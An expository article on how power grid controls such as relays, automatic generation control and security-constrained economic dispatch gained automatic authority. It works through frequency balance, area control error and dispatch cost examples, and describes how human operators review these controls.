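# From Advisory Tools to Automatic Authority in Grid Operations

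## How a power grid is run and who may act on it

An electric power grid is the network of generators, high-voltage lines and substations that carries electricity from power plants to the people who use it. A system operator, the organisation that runs a transmission grid, monitors it from a control room day and night. People make many of the decisions there, but some controls change a generator's output, disconnect a plant or open a line automatically. These controls have automatic authority, which is permission to act on equipment without a person approving the action. The oldest of them predate the digital computer. Machine learning arrived much later, and most of its tools in control rooms lack this authority and only inform or recommend.

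### Balance, frequency and limits

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generators must supply, at every moment, what customers consume plus what the lines lose as heat. If supply falls short, the grid draws the difference from the energy of the generators' heavy spinning rotors, which slow down. Generators on the same alternating-current network turn in step, so the frequency falls across the whole network from its normal value of 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America or 50 in Europe. A surplus speeds up the rotors and raises the frequency.

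The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the continent's bulk grid. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) compares frequency to the water level in a town's supply tanks. Customers draw water and pumps replace it, and an engineer can tell from the level alone whether the pumps are keeping up. Utilities that connect their tanks share one level and can help each other when a pump fails.

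Small frequency deviations are constant and harmless. Large ones can grow, because power plants disconnect at abnormal frequencies to protect their machinery, and each plant that leaves a grid already short of power makes the shortage worse. In a petition about its frequency standard, NERC (2019) named widespread blackouts as a possible result. The last defence is under-frequency load shedding, in which relays cut off blocks of customers when frequency drops to a set value. Dagle and Schoenwald (2021), in *Automatic Control Systems*, a white paper on research priorities for the US Department of Energy, put that value above 59 hertz in North America. Relays therefore start cutting off customers before frequency has fallen two per cent below its nominal value.

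Voltage also has to be controlled, but more locally than frequency. It depends heavily on reactive power, the part of an alternating-current flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields but delivers no net energy. Reactive power travels poorly over distance, so a grid can have the right frequency everywhere and still have a dangerous voltage in one region.

Both heat and stability limit how much power a line can carry. Current heats a conductor, which expands and sags towards the ground. Long lines often reach a stability limit well before they get too hot. During a short circuit, nearby generators cannot deliver their power, so they speed up, and if the fault lasts too long they cannot resynchronize with the rest of the grid. The longest fault they can withstand is the critical clearing time, which, as Dagle and Schoenwald note, is often a main consideration in rating a stability-limited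 line. Faster circuit breakers allowed engineers to put more power on the same wires. That gain depends on the breakers opening automatically, because the rating is based on a fault ending within a few cycles, which is too little time for a person to approve the opening.

The Pacific AC Intertie, a group of 500-kilovolt lines between the Pacific Northwest and California, has this kind of limit. The lines are long, with little generation in the middle. If one line trips while the group is carrying too much power, the total flow has to fall immediately, or power will shift onto weaker lines farther east and may overload them.

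This is why system operators plan for the next failure as well as the present state. A contingency is the possible loss of a line, generator or other element, and N-1 security means that the grid can survive any single such loss. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official inquiry into the 2003 blackout, lists the criterion among the basic concepts of reliable operation. Meeting it costs money because it leaves some capacity unused. Suppose two identical lines, each able to carry 1,000 megawatts, connect a cheap power plant to a city. Together they could carry 2,000 megawatts, but under N-1 the system operator normally sends no more than 1,000, because if one line fails the other must carry the full flow. An automatic scheme that could cut the flow fast enough after a failure would free some of the unused capacity, so granting automatic authority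 can have a financial benefit as well as a safety one.

### The control room

Control-room operators work mainly through the energy management system (EMS). This software collects measurements from substations and plants, uses them to estimate the state of the whole grid, and sends commands back. It has to estimate because meters are sparse and imperfect, and because it polls them in sequence. According to NERC, a typical round takes two to six seconds, so the readings on a screen do not all describe the same instant. The EMS also simulates the loss of individual grid elements, one at a time, and lists the losses (called contingencies) that would violate an operating limit.

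North America has roughly 100 balancing areas, each responsible for matching its own generation to its own demand and scheduled trades. The control-room operator in each area monitors the area control error (ACE), the number of megawatts by which the area is over- or under-generating after allowing for its duty to support frequency. The operator must also keep flows and voltages within limits and restore N-1 security after a failure, so that the grid can withstand the next one. To do this, the operator can change generation schedules, call on reserves, switch lines, telephone plants and neighbouring control rooms, and, in an emergency, order that customers be disconnected. Reliability coordinators oversee the balancing areas and the wider region.

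### How quickly things happen

The following table combines NERC's ranges for frequency control with Dagle and Schoenwald's figures for protection. The ranges overlap, and the boundaries between them are partly convention.

| Event or control | Time | What a person can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| A relay detects a short circuit and signals a breaker | About 5 milliseconds | Nothing; engineers chose the settings beforehand |
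| The breaker clears the fault | A few cycles of 1/60 second | Nothing |
| Spinning machines give up stored energy | 0–12 seconds | Nothing |
| Groups of generators swing against each other | Seconds | Reduce line flows, if the swings persist |
| Governors adjust individual generators | First seconds to about a minute | Very little |
| Automatic generation control (AGC) restores frequency and scheduled exchanges | 1–10 minutes | Supervise, and suspend it if needed |
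| Redispatch and replacement of reserves | Minutes to hours | Review, decide and instruct |

A governor controls the speed of an individual generator, much like cruise control in a car. It raises the generator's output when frequency falls and lowers it when frequency rises. Governors stop a fall in frequency but do not return it to normal; automatic generation control (AGC) does that. In electromechanical swings, which can follow a disturbance, generators in one region may run slightly ahead of those in another, then slightly behind, while power surges back and forth on the lines between them. *On Stability of Automatic Generation Control* (Simpson-Porco and Monshizadeh, 2021) shows these swings on the same curve as the fall and recovery of frequency, and models AGC with time constants of 30 to 200 seconds. By the time AGC has had much effect, the swings are either dying out or have become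 a separate problem.

A person can act quickly enough only for the entries towards the bottom of the table. If an EMS refreshes every four seconds, the grid goes through 240 cycles between updates, and a relay can detect a fault and a breaker clear it long before anything appears on a screen. In NERC's example from the western grid, frequency reaches its lowest point about ten seconds after the loss of a large generator. The operator would have seen two or three updates by then. Noticing an alarm takes a moment, but the operator still has to work out which of many alarms points to the cause, choose a remedy and send a command or make a call. No single figure covers all of these steps, but a minute would be quick for an unfamiliar event, and several minutes seems a fairer estimate.

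The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal illustrates this. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission system operators, attributed the collapse to a combination of factors that led to fast voltage increases and a cascade of generator disconnections. The trade outlet Digital Substation reports that the cascade lasted about 90 seconds and that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts, its entire load. Even a control-room operator who understood the situation at once would have had time for perhaps one or two actions.

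Speed also explains why engineers made the fast controls local. A control that needs data from a thousand kilometres away depends on communications that may be slow or may fail, so wide-area controls were left to work slowly, usually under supervision. One advantage is that the grid does not collapse as soon as the control centre loses contact. Dagle and Schoenwald explain that if all communications for frequency control failed, plants would carry on from their last assigned outputs and governors would share out the changes between them, though the risk would grow the longer the outage lasted. Fast measurement networks and power electronics now make it possible to build controls that are both wide-area and fast. These controls raise the question of authority again, because they act over a large territory faster than any person can.

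### Four degrees of authority

Controls can be grouped into four main types by what has to happen between a control's output and a change in the equipment. This grouping is more useful here than "automatic" and "manual", which are too coarse for what follows.

Software with the lowest degree of authority only advises, so its recommendations affect the grid only if an operator acts on them. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the system operator for most of Texas, describes decision-support tools that would give operators such recommendations in real time.

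A control with the next degree of authority acts after an operator approves. In redispatch, for example, software can calculate new outputs for a set of generators, which a control-room operator reviews before releasing the instructions. Some system operators supervise routine instructions much less closely.

AGC has a third degree of authority, which is to act unless stopped. It sends raise and lower signals to generators throughout the day, and nobody approves them one by one. The control-room operator can suspend AGC or take a particular generator off it, but can hardly ever veto a single signal, because the signal has usually gone out before anyone could consider it.

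Finally, a control may act alone. A protective relay on a transmission line opens a breaker based on its own measurements, and the control-room operator learns of it afterwards. Technicians can take a relay out of service, but unlike with AGC, nobody can switch it off during the event.

These degrees describe individual actions, and a single scheme may combine several of them. A remedial action scheme (RAS) takes preset corrective actions when it detects preset grid conditions, but it must first be armed. A person may approve the arming on a computer's advice, and an hour later the scheme may trip a power plant on its own. Calling the scheme "automatic" would be true but would omit the person's judgement about whether to arm it.

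Protective relays had the highest degree of authority from early on. The first ones were electromechanical devices in which magnetism worked against the tension of a spring, and no one could have stood beside each of them to confirm its action. Digital relays later took over the job with much the same authority, although the technology was very different. In February 1971, Pacific Gas and Electric connected an experimental minicomputer-based relay to a 230-kilovolt line in California, in parallel with the existing electromechanical relays. The first generation of digital relays imitated the equipment they replaced, and functions such as fault location and self-diagnosis were added later.

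That permission is narrow. A typical line relay takes local measurements, compares them with settings that engineers worked out in advance, and opens particular breakers. It has no information about the grid as a whole. Protection that disconnects a generator at excessive voltage may save the generator but may also bring a regional collapse closer. The industry accepted long ago that equipment may act alone where waiting would be worse, although the use of relays does not show that acting alone is safe in general. The current disagreement is over which further actions may be automatic and on what terms.

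### Rules, optimisations and learned models

The terms depend partly on the kind of calculation that produces the action. Engineers can write a rule, write a problem for a computer to solve, or train a model on examples.

A distance relay follows a written rule. It uses voltage and current to estimate how far away a fault is, then assigns the fault to a zone. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) describes how relays without communication links rely on time delays to trip only the necessary components. A relay responds immediately to a fault in its nearest zone but waits before responding to one further away, so that a relay closer to the fault can clear it first. An engineer who knows the settings can work out beforehand what the relay will do for any given measurements, even in situations where the rule works badly.

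In an optimisation, by contrast, engineers state a goal, such as the lowest total cost of generation, and a list of limits, such as the maximum flow on each line, with further limits to cover contingencies. A solver then searches for the generator outputs that meet the goal within the limits. Nobody needs to know the answer in advance, because engineers can check it fairly easily by adding up the outputs, calculating the flows and comparing them with the limits. The check is only as reliable as the data and grid model behind it, so it won't cover a line that is missing from the model.

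A learned model gets its behaviour from training on data or simulation. It is usually a neural network, a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps with many adjustable numbers. In one common training method, software feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. In deep reinforcement learning (DRL), the network tries actions on a simulated grid, a formula scores the outcomes, and the software adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring actions more likely, so it doesn't need a list of correct answers.

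Engineers still choose the examples, the score and the form of the neural network, but they do not write the rule that links a particular grid condition to a particular action. They generally cannot find an instruction such as "keep this line below its limit" anywhere in the model's numbers. Anyone can enter a condition and check the output, but a large grid has far more possible conditions than anyone can test. Good test results are evidence about untested conditions only to the extent that those conditions resemble the tested ones. Dagle and Schoenwald ask that any advanced grid control act appropriately in highly unusual circumstances, including grid layouts nobody has encountered before. Written rules and optimisations can also fail to do this, but it is harder to predict where a learned model will fail.

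Real systems often mix these methods. A learned model may forecast demand for an optimisation that sets generator outputs, or it may propose an action that a conventional calculation checks against the grid's limits before it is carried out. In the second arrangement, the learned model could run in a closed loop, where the system measures the grid, acts on it and measures again with no person in between. A written rule could still block any proposal that breaks a known limit.

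## Automatic generation control

Automatic generation control (AGC) took over a job that dispatchers once did by telephone. When a dispatcher saw the frequency fall, he or she called a power station to ask for more output, and someone there adjusted the generator by hand. *Calculating the Grid* (Cohn, Molzahn and Dhople, 2025) describes early operators who kept their networks steady with telephones, mechanical devices, hand-drawn charts and their own experience. The work became harder as neighbouring companies connected their grids, because dispatchers then had to manage the flow on the tie lines between them as well as the frequency.

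### From the telephone to the controller

The first step was better measurement. Nathan Cohn, an engineer who spent his career on this problem, described the early devices in *The way we were* (1988). One was a chart recorder whose motor was strong enough to close an electrical contact as well as move a pen, so it could also adjust a machine. Another was a converter that turned a power flow into a small electrical signal. A third was the synchronous motor, which drove electric clocks in step with the grid's frequency. When the grid runs at 59.98 hertz instead of 60, such a clock loses 1.2 seconds an hour, so a dispatcher could compare it with an accurate clock to see how far the frequency had strayed over a day.

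Automatic frequency control came next. *Control of Load, Frequency, and Time of Interconnected Systems*, an early paper by a meter engineer at Ontario's public power commission, describes experience using it on connected systems in Ontario and Quebec with a combined generating capacity of 1,650 megawatts.

When several companies share a network, neither frequency nor tie-line flow is an adequate guide on its own. A controller that responds only to frequency will raise its company's output for every shortage, including other companies' shortages. If a neighbour loses a generator and draws extra power, a controller that responds only to tie-line flow will cut its own area's generation to bring the flow back to schedule, reducing support for the neighbour when frequency is already low.

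The solution, known as tie-line bias control, was to combine the two measurements. Simpson-Porco (2020), in *A Dynamic Stability and Performance Analysis of Automatic Generation Control*, credits Cohn and R. Brandt with proposing it independently and dates its successful use from the late 1940s. Patents issued to Cohn between 1956 and 1966 described how to coordinate it with other aims, such as generating more power from the cheaper plants.

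Nathan Cohn joined Leeds & Northrup on graduating in 1927 and stayed for 48 years, according to Bloor's *Nathan Cohn*, a memorial tribute for the US National Academy of Engineering. Lecture notes from Iowa State University, *AGC (Chapter 9 of W&W)*, credit the invention of AGC to engineers led by Cohn but wrongly place them at General Electric. Leeds & Northrup made measuring instruments and controllers, which fits the way AGC grew out of recorders and meters.

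Utilities adopted digital computers later, and slowly. The historian Julie Cohn, who is Nathan Cohn's daughter and drew on his papers for *The grid*, found in *Transitions From Analog to Digital Computing in Electric Power Systems* (2015) that many utilities kept their analogue machines for years after digital ones were on sale. By 1965 computers were helping with load and frequency control, according to Cohn and colleagues, but the industry did not complete the change from analogue to digital until the mid-1980s. In 1974 *Scientific American* still referred to the computer's "cautious introduction" when introducing Glavitsch's *Computer Control of Electric-Power Systems*. Generators were therefore already under the automatic authority of an analogue controller when digital computers took over the calculations for AGC.

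### The area control error

AGC works from the area control error (ACE), which each area calculates from its own measurements:

ACE = (T − T₀) − 10B(F − F₀)

T and T₀ are the area's actual and scheduled net exports in megawatts, and F and F₀ are the actual and scheduled frequencies in hertz. B is the frequency bias, an estimate of how much the area's generators and loads respond to a change in frequency. It is measured in megawatts per 0.1 hertz, which is why the equation has a factor of 10, and it is negative because generation rises when frequency falls. A negative ACE means the area is generating too little.

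Suppose an area has scheduled an export of 200 megawatts but is exporting only 170. Its B is −50, and frequency is 0.02 hertz low. The first term is 170 − 200 = −30 megawatts. The second is −10 × (−50) × (−0.02) = −10 megawatts, so ACE is −40 megawatts. The area is exporting 30 megawatts less than scheduled and is also failing to provide the 10 megawatts of support it should give the network at that frequency.

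Now suppose that the area is balanced and exporting its 200 megawatts when a generator fails in another area. Frequency again settles 0.02 hertz low. The area's governors respond by adding 10 megawatts, which flow out over the tie lines, so the export rises to 210. ACE is 10 − 10 = 0, so AGC does not adjust the area's generators, and the governors keep supplying the extra 10 megawatts.

The same arithmetic shows which area has to act. Suppose the rest of the network forms a second area with a B of −450, and its failed generator was producing 100 megawatts. When frequency is 0.02 hertz low, governors and loads in the second area make up 90 of those megawatts, and the first area supplies the other 10. The second area's ACE is −10 − 90 = −100 megawatts, which matches the generation it lost. As its AGC raises generation by 100 megawatts, frequency recovers, the first area's governors reduce their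 generators' output, and the extra export falls to zero.

Neither area needs information about what happened in the other. This mattered in practice because, by the late 1970s, the eastern North American network had about 220 utilities and agencies in some 100 control areas. They had to agree on a common frequency and matching exchange schedules, but they did not need a central computer to direct all their plants.

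If B matches the area's real response, ACE equals the area's true imbalance. Otherwise, as Simpson-Porco (2020) shows in *On Area Control Errors, Area Injection Errors, and Textbook Automatic Generation Control*, ACE is only a proxy that is zero when every area is balanced but whose size can be misleading at other times. If the first area had set B at −100 in the second example, its ACE would have been 10 − 20 = −10 megawatts, and AGC would have started raising generation in response to another area's loss.

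B is difficult to set because the real response changes with the season, the mix of loads and which plants are running. Many governors also ignore small deviations. In one of Simpson-Porco's simulations, they do nothing until frequency is 0.036 hertz off, which is more than the entire deviation in the examples above. Some areas set the bias at 10 per cent of peak load per hertz instead of estimating their response. Simpson-Porco, citing a 2011 NERC document, says this made the bias in the eastern network roughly twice what it should have been.

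Cohn held that too much bias was better than too little, because an area with too little withdraws help from a neighbour in need. He added that this withdrawal would be appreciably larger than the surplus help from an area whose bias was too high by the same amount. Simpson-Porco found that this second claim is true only for extreme errors, and that the two effects are nearly the same size for realistic ones. A drawback of excess bias is that it makes an area's ACE more sensitive to its own load changes.

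### From the error to the generators

The raw ACE is noisy, because customers switch things on and off all the time and the meters do not all report at the same instant. AGC software therefore filters it first, so that generators do not chase fluctuations that would cancel out anyway. The filtered error then goes to an integral controller, which keeps a running total. In the simplest version,

τ × (rate of change of η) = −ACE

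where η is the total correction in megawatts that AGC is asking for and τ is the time constant of 30 to 200 seconds mentioned earlier. While ACE is negative, η keeps rising. It stops when ACE reaches zero and holds its value there, which is why AGC, unlike a governor, can remove an error completely.

If an area is 40 megawatts short and τ is 100 seconds, η at first rises by 0.4 megawatts a second. As generation increases, ACE shrinks and η rises more slowly. If B is accurate and the generators respond promptly, AGC has supplied about 25 of the 40 megawatts after 100 seconds and 38 after five minutes.

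AGC divides the correction, η, among the participating generators by fixed shares called participation factors, which add up to one. Each generator's new setpoint is its base point, the output that economic dispatch assigned it, plus its share of η, and the software keeps each setpoint within the unit's limits. Three generators with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent would contribute 20, 12 and 8 megawatts to a 40-megawatt correction. If the third has room for only 5, ACE stays negative a little longer, η rises to nearly 44, and the first two make up the difference. Some units receive the setpoint itself, while others, especially older ones, receive raise and lower pulses until they reach it.

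AGC is deliberately slow because governors and turbines respond within seconds to tens of seconds, in ways that engineers can model only roughly, and measurements reach the control centre late. A fast AGC would correct errors that the governors were already dealing with, and the two could work against each other.

### Limits, suspension and two failures

AGC has authority over only some of the plants in an area, and only part of each plant's range. It cannot start a generator that is off or make one change output faster than its ramp rate. A unit that can change by 4 megawatts a minute needs five minutes to deliver 20. During that time a simple integral controller would keep adding to its accumulated error and then overshoot, so engineers add logic that limits the accumulation when the generators cannot keep up.

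Faulty measurements are a greater danger. Suppose the meter on a tie line exporting 120 megawatts fails and reads zero. The calculated ACE drops by 120 megawatts, and AGC would call for 120 megawatts of unneeded generation. AGC programs therefore typically suspend themselves when an essential reading is missing or flagged as bad. The control-room operator can also switch AGC off or bring in a backup meter. While AGC is suspended, the plants behave as they would if the control centre lost its communications.

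This safeguard works only if the software can recognise the fault. On 10 January 2019 the frequency of the continental European grid fell to about 49.8 hertz. ENTSO-E's investigation found that readings from tie lines between Germany and Austria had frozen at old values. The frozen readings were still plausible, so the load-frequency control that used them (the European counterpart of AGC) kept correcting the wrong error for a long time. The resulting long-lasting frequency deviation coincided with the dip that often occurs in the evening when plants change their schedules on the hour. The French system operator cut off industrial customers whose contracts allowed interruption.

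The official inquiry into the North American blackout of 14 August 2003 found that FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the trouble began, lost AGC twice that afternoon, for about 15 minutes each time, when both servers that ran it were down. The inquiry did not find that this affected the blackout. FirstEnergy also lost its alarms, which ran on the same computer system. This mattered far more, because its control-room operators did not know that lines were failing.

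Two incidents are not much to generalise from, but they fit AGC's design. The grid can do without AGC for a while, because governors work without it and none of its own work has to happen within seconds. AGC running on bad data is worse than no AGC, because it keeps pushing generation in the wrong direction, slowly enough that the error may look like ordinary drift.

### Judging performance afterwards

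Nobody reviews AGC's signals one at a time, so NERC uses its standards to assess the resulting ACE over minutes, hours and a whole year. The industry took a long time to settle on how to do this. In 1975 its annual reliability report noted that areas were controlling their generation less well than before. An area that regulated badly took unscheduled power from its neighbours, who bore the cost. Cohn complained a few years later that, after more than thirty years of tie-line bias control, there was still no precise way to tell which area was at fault.

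By 2010 NERC was using two indices of control performance, and *Estimation of Frequency Control Performance Using Probability Distribution of Load Change* (Wickramasinghe, 2010) starts from them. How to measure performance was evidently still an open question, because the US energy regulator funded Illian's *Frequency Control Performance Measurement and Requirements* in the same year. NERC has since kept the first index, Control Performance Standard 1 (CPS1), and replaced the second, which capped the average ACE over ten-minute periods.

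CPS1 scores an area over the past twelve months. For every minute, the calculation divides the area's average ACE by −10B and multiplies the result by the frequency deviation. The product is positive when the area is making the deviation worse and negative when the area is helping to correct it. The calculation then divides the yearly average of these products by the square of a target for the network and subtracts the result from 2. An area passes at 100 per cent or more, and one that held its ACE at zero all year would score 200 per cent.

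In the first example above, ACE was −40 megawatts, −10B was 500 and frequency was 0.02 hertz low. The product is −0.08 × −0.02 = 0.0016. With the eastern network's target of 0.018 hertz, that minute scores about −294 per cent. If the area had been over-generating by 40 megawatts at the same low frequency, the minute would have scored about 694 per cent. The standard thus allows errors that help correct the frequency, which avoids some unnecessary generator movement.

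The second current measure is the Balancing Authority ACE Limit (BAAL), which works over a shorter period. An area may not exceed its limit for more than 30 consecutive minutes, and the limit tightens as frequency moves further from schedule. For the area in the example, the limit is about −73 megawatts when frequency is 0.02 hertz low, so an ACE of −40 megawatts is allowed. At 0.04 hertz low, the limit is about −36 megawatts, and the area could keep the same ACE for no more than 30 minutes. After the sudden loss of a large generator, a separate NERC standard generally gives the responsible area 15 minutes to restore its ACE.

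These measures give an area a strong reason to keep its AGC working well, but they don't prevent AGC from sending a bad signal. If the instructions were wrong or the reserves too small, an area could break the 30-minute limit even though every generator followed its instructions.

### Deployment before proof

Each area tunes its AGC separately, but all the areas act on the same frequency. One area's correction changes the frequency and the tie-line flows that the others measure, so the controllers could in principle keep disturbing one another instead of settling.

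Engineers put AGC into service without a general proof that this would not happen. The standard textbook analysis concerns equilibrium and establishes that if the network comes to rest with every ACE at zero, then frequency and exchanges are on schedule. Cohn's argument for matching B to an area's real response also concerned equilibrium. Researchers mostly used simulation to study whether the network reaches equilibrium, and their results depended on the grid they had chosen to model. Simpson-Porco writes that he found no stability analysis of interconnected AGC in the literature before his own, which came about seventy years after deployment. His claim is fairly narrow, since he acknowledges earlier work on simplified models of areas.

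His proof uses the fact that AGC acts slowly. He assumes that, for any fixed setpoints, the governors bring the grid to a stable operating point. If AGC changes the setpoints slowly enough, the grid is always close to such a point, and the details of turbines and governors can be left out. The resulting model is much smaller and contains only the AGC settings and each area's response to frequency. If all areas have the same time constant τ and no generator is at its limit, disturbances in this model die away at the rate 1/τ, except for one component. Its rate is 1/τ multiplied by the ratio of the sum of all the areas' bias settings to the sum of their real responses (both taken as positive numbers). That ratio is always above zero, so this component also dies away. If every area set its bias at half the correct value, the component would take twice as long to die away.

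Under the general theorem, every area's ACE goes to zero for any choice of bias settings, even if the time constants differ, provided that the fastest AGC on the network is slow enough. Simpson-Porco also compared the small model with a detailed simulation of two areas and four generators, adding 50 megawatts of load first in one area and then in the other. The two models agreed closely except just after each disturbance, when the governors were still responding.

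The theorem has conditions that real grids do not fully meet. Each area must have enough reserve for its own disturbance, and the analysis leaves out governor deadbands and the gaps between measurements. Actual AGC programs also contain much custom logic. The result therefore explains why AGC has worked, but it does not guarantee that any particular installation will work.

The late analysis found a flaw in a version of AGC that appears in standard textbooks. This version adds the difference between each generator's setpoint and its measured output to the ACE. Simpson-Porco showed that, with the usual bias setting, this counts the governors' response twice, so one area's AGC reacts to disturbances in another. To avoid that, an area would need a much lower bias that covers only the response of its loads. Without that change, the network would still settle, according to the same theorem, but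 areas would respond unnecessarily to each other's disturbances. Equilibrium analysis had missed this because the equilibrium is the same either way.

The theorem also does not give a figure for how slow AGC must be. As in the 1950s, engineers rely on keeping AGC much slower than the governors and on experience with their own plants.

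## Economic and security-constrained dispatch

Economic dispatch sets the base points around which AGC makes its small corrections. It divides expected demand among the generators already running to minimize total cost. Dispatchers once did this with slide rules and charts. Large system operators in the United States now do it by computer about every five minutes, and the calculation includes transmission line limits.

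### The equal-incremental-cost rule

The calculation rests on incremental cost, which is what a generator would spend to produce one more megawatt-hour at its present output. A lecture from Texas A&M University (2026) uses two generators whose costs, in dollars an hour, are

C₁ = 1,000 + 20P₁ + 0.01P₁²

C₂ = 400 + 15P₂ + 0.03P₂²

where P₁ and P₂ are their outputs in megawatts. The incremental costs are the derivatives, 20 + 0.02P₁ and 15 + 0.06P₂ dollars per megawatt-hour. At outputs of 250 and 150 megawatts they are $25 and $24, so moving one megawatt from the first generator to the second saves about a dollar an hour. Each further megawatt saves less, because the first generator's incremental cost falls and the second's rises. At 237.5 and 162.5 megawatts both are $24.75, and there is nothing left to gain.

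This is the equal-incremental-cost rule. Total cost is lowest when every generator that is free to move up or down has the same incremental cost. A generator already at its maximum stays there even if its incremental cost is below the others', and an expensive one may have to stay at its minimum. In the example, the rule saves $6.25 an hour compared with the starting point and $56.25 compared with splitting the 400 megawatts equally. Both savings are small relative to the total cost of nearly $10,000 an hour, but even the smaller one comes to about $55,000 over a year.

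*Economic Dispatch Calculation*, a teaching module by Sheble and McCalley (2000), relates the shared incremental cost to the Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the minimum cost would rise if demand rose by one megawatt. Electricity markets later based their prices on this multiplier.

Transmission losses complicate the rule. If five per cent of each extra megawatt from a distant plant turns into heat on the way, power that costs $20 at the plant costs about $21.05 on delivery. The comparison has to use the delivered cost, and the calculation was laborious by hand because the losses depend on how much every other plant is producing.

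### From charts to control signals

*Perpetually Laborious: Computing Electric Power Transmission before the Electronic Computer* describes the large, skilled workforce that did transmission calculations before the 1940s, using tools that ranged from cheap slide rules to uncommon special-purpose machines. In dispatch, the results of such work were advisory. A dispatcher still had to read them and telephone the power stations.

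Analogue dispatch computers took over the arithmetic by representing costs and losses as electrical quantities. A patent titled *Electric power transmission computer* describes one with a separate section for each generating station. It also explains how to solve the dispatch equations in advance for loads from light to heavy and plot the answers. The resulting chart is still an advisory tool, giving the correct dispatch for any load.

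West Penn Power and Westinghouse developed an economic dispatch computer that went into service in February 1957 at Charleroi, Pennsylvania. *The economic dispatch computer* (Hamilton and Osterle, 1958) reports that the office there had already been dispatching generators for three affiliated companies for many years. Such a computer could serve as the dispatcher's calculator or, with the right connections, control the plants directly. General Electric built an analogue system for direct control, in which computing loops kept the turbine generators loaded according to incremental cost, so automatic authority over economic dispatch did not require a digital computer.

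Manufacturers offered digital programs for the problem by the mid-1950s, but the computers had little memory and ran them slowly. Utilities also liked equipment they could relate to the grid. Cohn and colleagues quote an engineer who saw "a very decided psychological advantage" in the network analyser, a scale model of the grid made of electrical components, because it looked so much like the real one. Digital dispatch systems were eventually connected directly to the plants, as some analogue systems had been. The patent *Economic dispatch technique for interconnected power systems* covers a computer that sends dispatch signals to the equipment controlling the generating units. In many control rooms AGC carried these signals, and lecture notes from Iowa State University still list this as one of its functions.

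The cheapest dispatch could overload the remaining lines if one failed, and checking for this meant recalculating the flows for every possible failure. Two events in the 1960s made such checks more practical. In November 1965, a relay tripped near Niagara Falls and started a blackout that cut off 30 million customers, after which utilities began ordering control centres that could run the checks. In 1967, William Tinney, an engineer at the Bonneville Power Administration in Oregon, published a way to do the calculations without storing or multiplying zeros. Most points on a grid connect directly to only a few others, so nearly all the entries in the matrix that describes it are zero (99.986 per cent in one 25,000-point model of the north-eastern United States).

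At first these checks were advisory too. The computer listed dangerous contingencies, and a dispatcher decided which plants to adjust. Security-constrained economic dispatch (SCED) combined the two calculations, so the solution already allowed for those contingencies.

Until the 1990s, a typical American utility owned both the plants and the lines, so it issued dispatch instructions internally. After restructuring, system operators in many regions owned no plants and had to instruct companies that competed with one another. Generators' offers replaced the utility's own cost estimates, and the dispatch calculation began to determine prices as well as outputs. Base points became instructions with financial consequences, issued under rules that every participant could read.

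### Minimum cost within limits

SCED chooses the outputs P₁ to Pₙ of n generators that minimise

C₁(P₁) + C₂(P₂) + … + Cₙ(Pₙ)

subject to four groups of constraints:

- Power balance: the outputs add up to demand plus losses.
- Generator limits: each output lies between the unit's minimum and maximum, and the unit can reach it in the time available.
- Line limits: the flow on each line is within its rating.
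- Post-contingency limits: after the loss of any one element on a list, the flow on each remaining line is within the rating that applies after a failure.

Real versions of SCED have the same structure but do more. The Texas system operator, ERCOT, also uses SCED to buy reserves, and because some customers there bid for power, the software maximises the value of the bids minus the cost of the offers.

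The software normally treats flows as linear to make the problem quick to solve. A shift factor gives the change in the flow on a line when a given generator produces one more megawatt. If the factor is 0.3, raising that generator by 10 megawatts adds 3 megawatts to the line. Engineers have had a full alternating-current version of the problem since 1962, but it is much harder to solve reliably on a large grid. The linear version leaves out voltage, so separate studies have to turn voltage and stability problems into megawatt limits that SCED can use.

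An example shows what the last group of constraints does. A city uses 250 megawatts. A distant plant offers power at $20 per megawatt-hour, delivered over two identical parallel lines, each limited to 150 megawatts. A second plant, beside the city, offers power at $40. Losses are negligible, both plants are large enough to supply the whole city, and the line limits are the same before and after a failure.

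If the dispatch ignores contingencies, the distant plant supplies everything. Each line carries 125 megawatts, and the cost is 250 × $20 = $5,000 an hour. But if one line fails, the other has to carry all 250 megawatts. N-1 security therefore caps the distant plant at 150 megawatts, and the local plant has to supply the other 100. Each line then runs at half its rating, and the cost rises to 150 × $20 + 100 × $40 = $7,000 an hour. The city pays the extra $2,000 an hour for protection against a failure that probably won't happen in that hour.

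The solution also puts a price on the limit, called its shadow price. If the surviving line could carry 151 megawatts, one megawatt of generation would move from the $40 plant to the $20 plant and the cost would fall by $20, so the shadow price is $20. Another megawatt of demand would cost $40 in the city but only $20 at the distant plant. These are the two locational marginal prices, which are used in markets that price power separately at each point on the grid.

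The city needs 100 megawatts from the local plant whatever the plant charges, so the plant could offer power at $400 and SCED would still have to take it. Minimising cost is a weak safeguard if a seller can set any price. ERCOT deals with this by running the optimisation twice. The first run applies only the line limits that enough sellers can relieve, and it produces reference prices. The second run applies all the limits but caps the offers of plants that could exploit the ones left out of the first run.

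### One run, from measurement to instruction

PJM operates the grid and the wholesale market in all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and in the District of Columbia. Each of its real-time runs starts with the EMS's estimate of the state of the grid, which the EMS updates every minute. Under the tariff text in PJM (2022), this estimate supplies generator outputs, loads, losses and the flows on congested lines.

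*Education* (Shah, 2024), a presentation by a PJM engineer, describes the rest of the cycle. SCED uses the generators' offers, forecasts of load and wind (which may come from machine learning), scheduled exchanges with neighbours, and settings that control-room operators enter, such as an adjustment to the load forecast. Every five minutes it solves for a target time ten minutes ahead. For the first five of those ten minutes, it accounts for the instructions generators are already following. Suppose a unit is producing 60 megawatts, can change by 2 megawatts a minute, and has an earlier instruction to go to 70. It can get there in five minutes, so SCED starts from 70. The unit can reach 80 in the next five minutes, so its new base point can be at most 80.

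PJM runs five cases each time. They take about a minute and a half to solve, and control-room operators have about two minutes to review them. Monitoring Analytics (2019), the firm that monitors PJM's market, defines a case's "approved time" as the moment operators approve it, and Shah defines a base point as an output from the approved case. So a person approves PJM's dispatch before the base points go out to the generators, which have five minutes to reach them.

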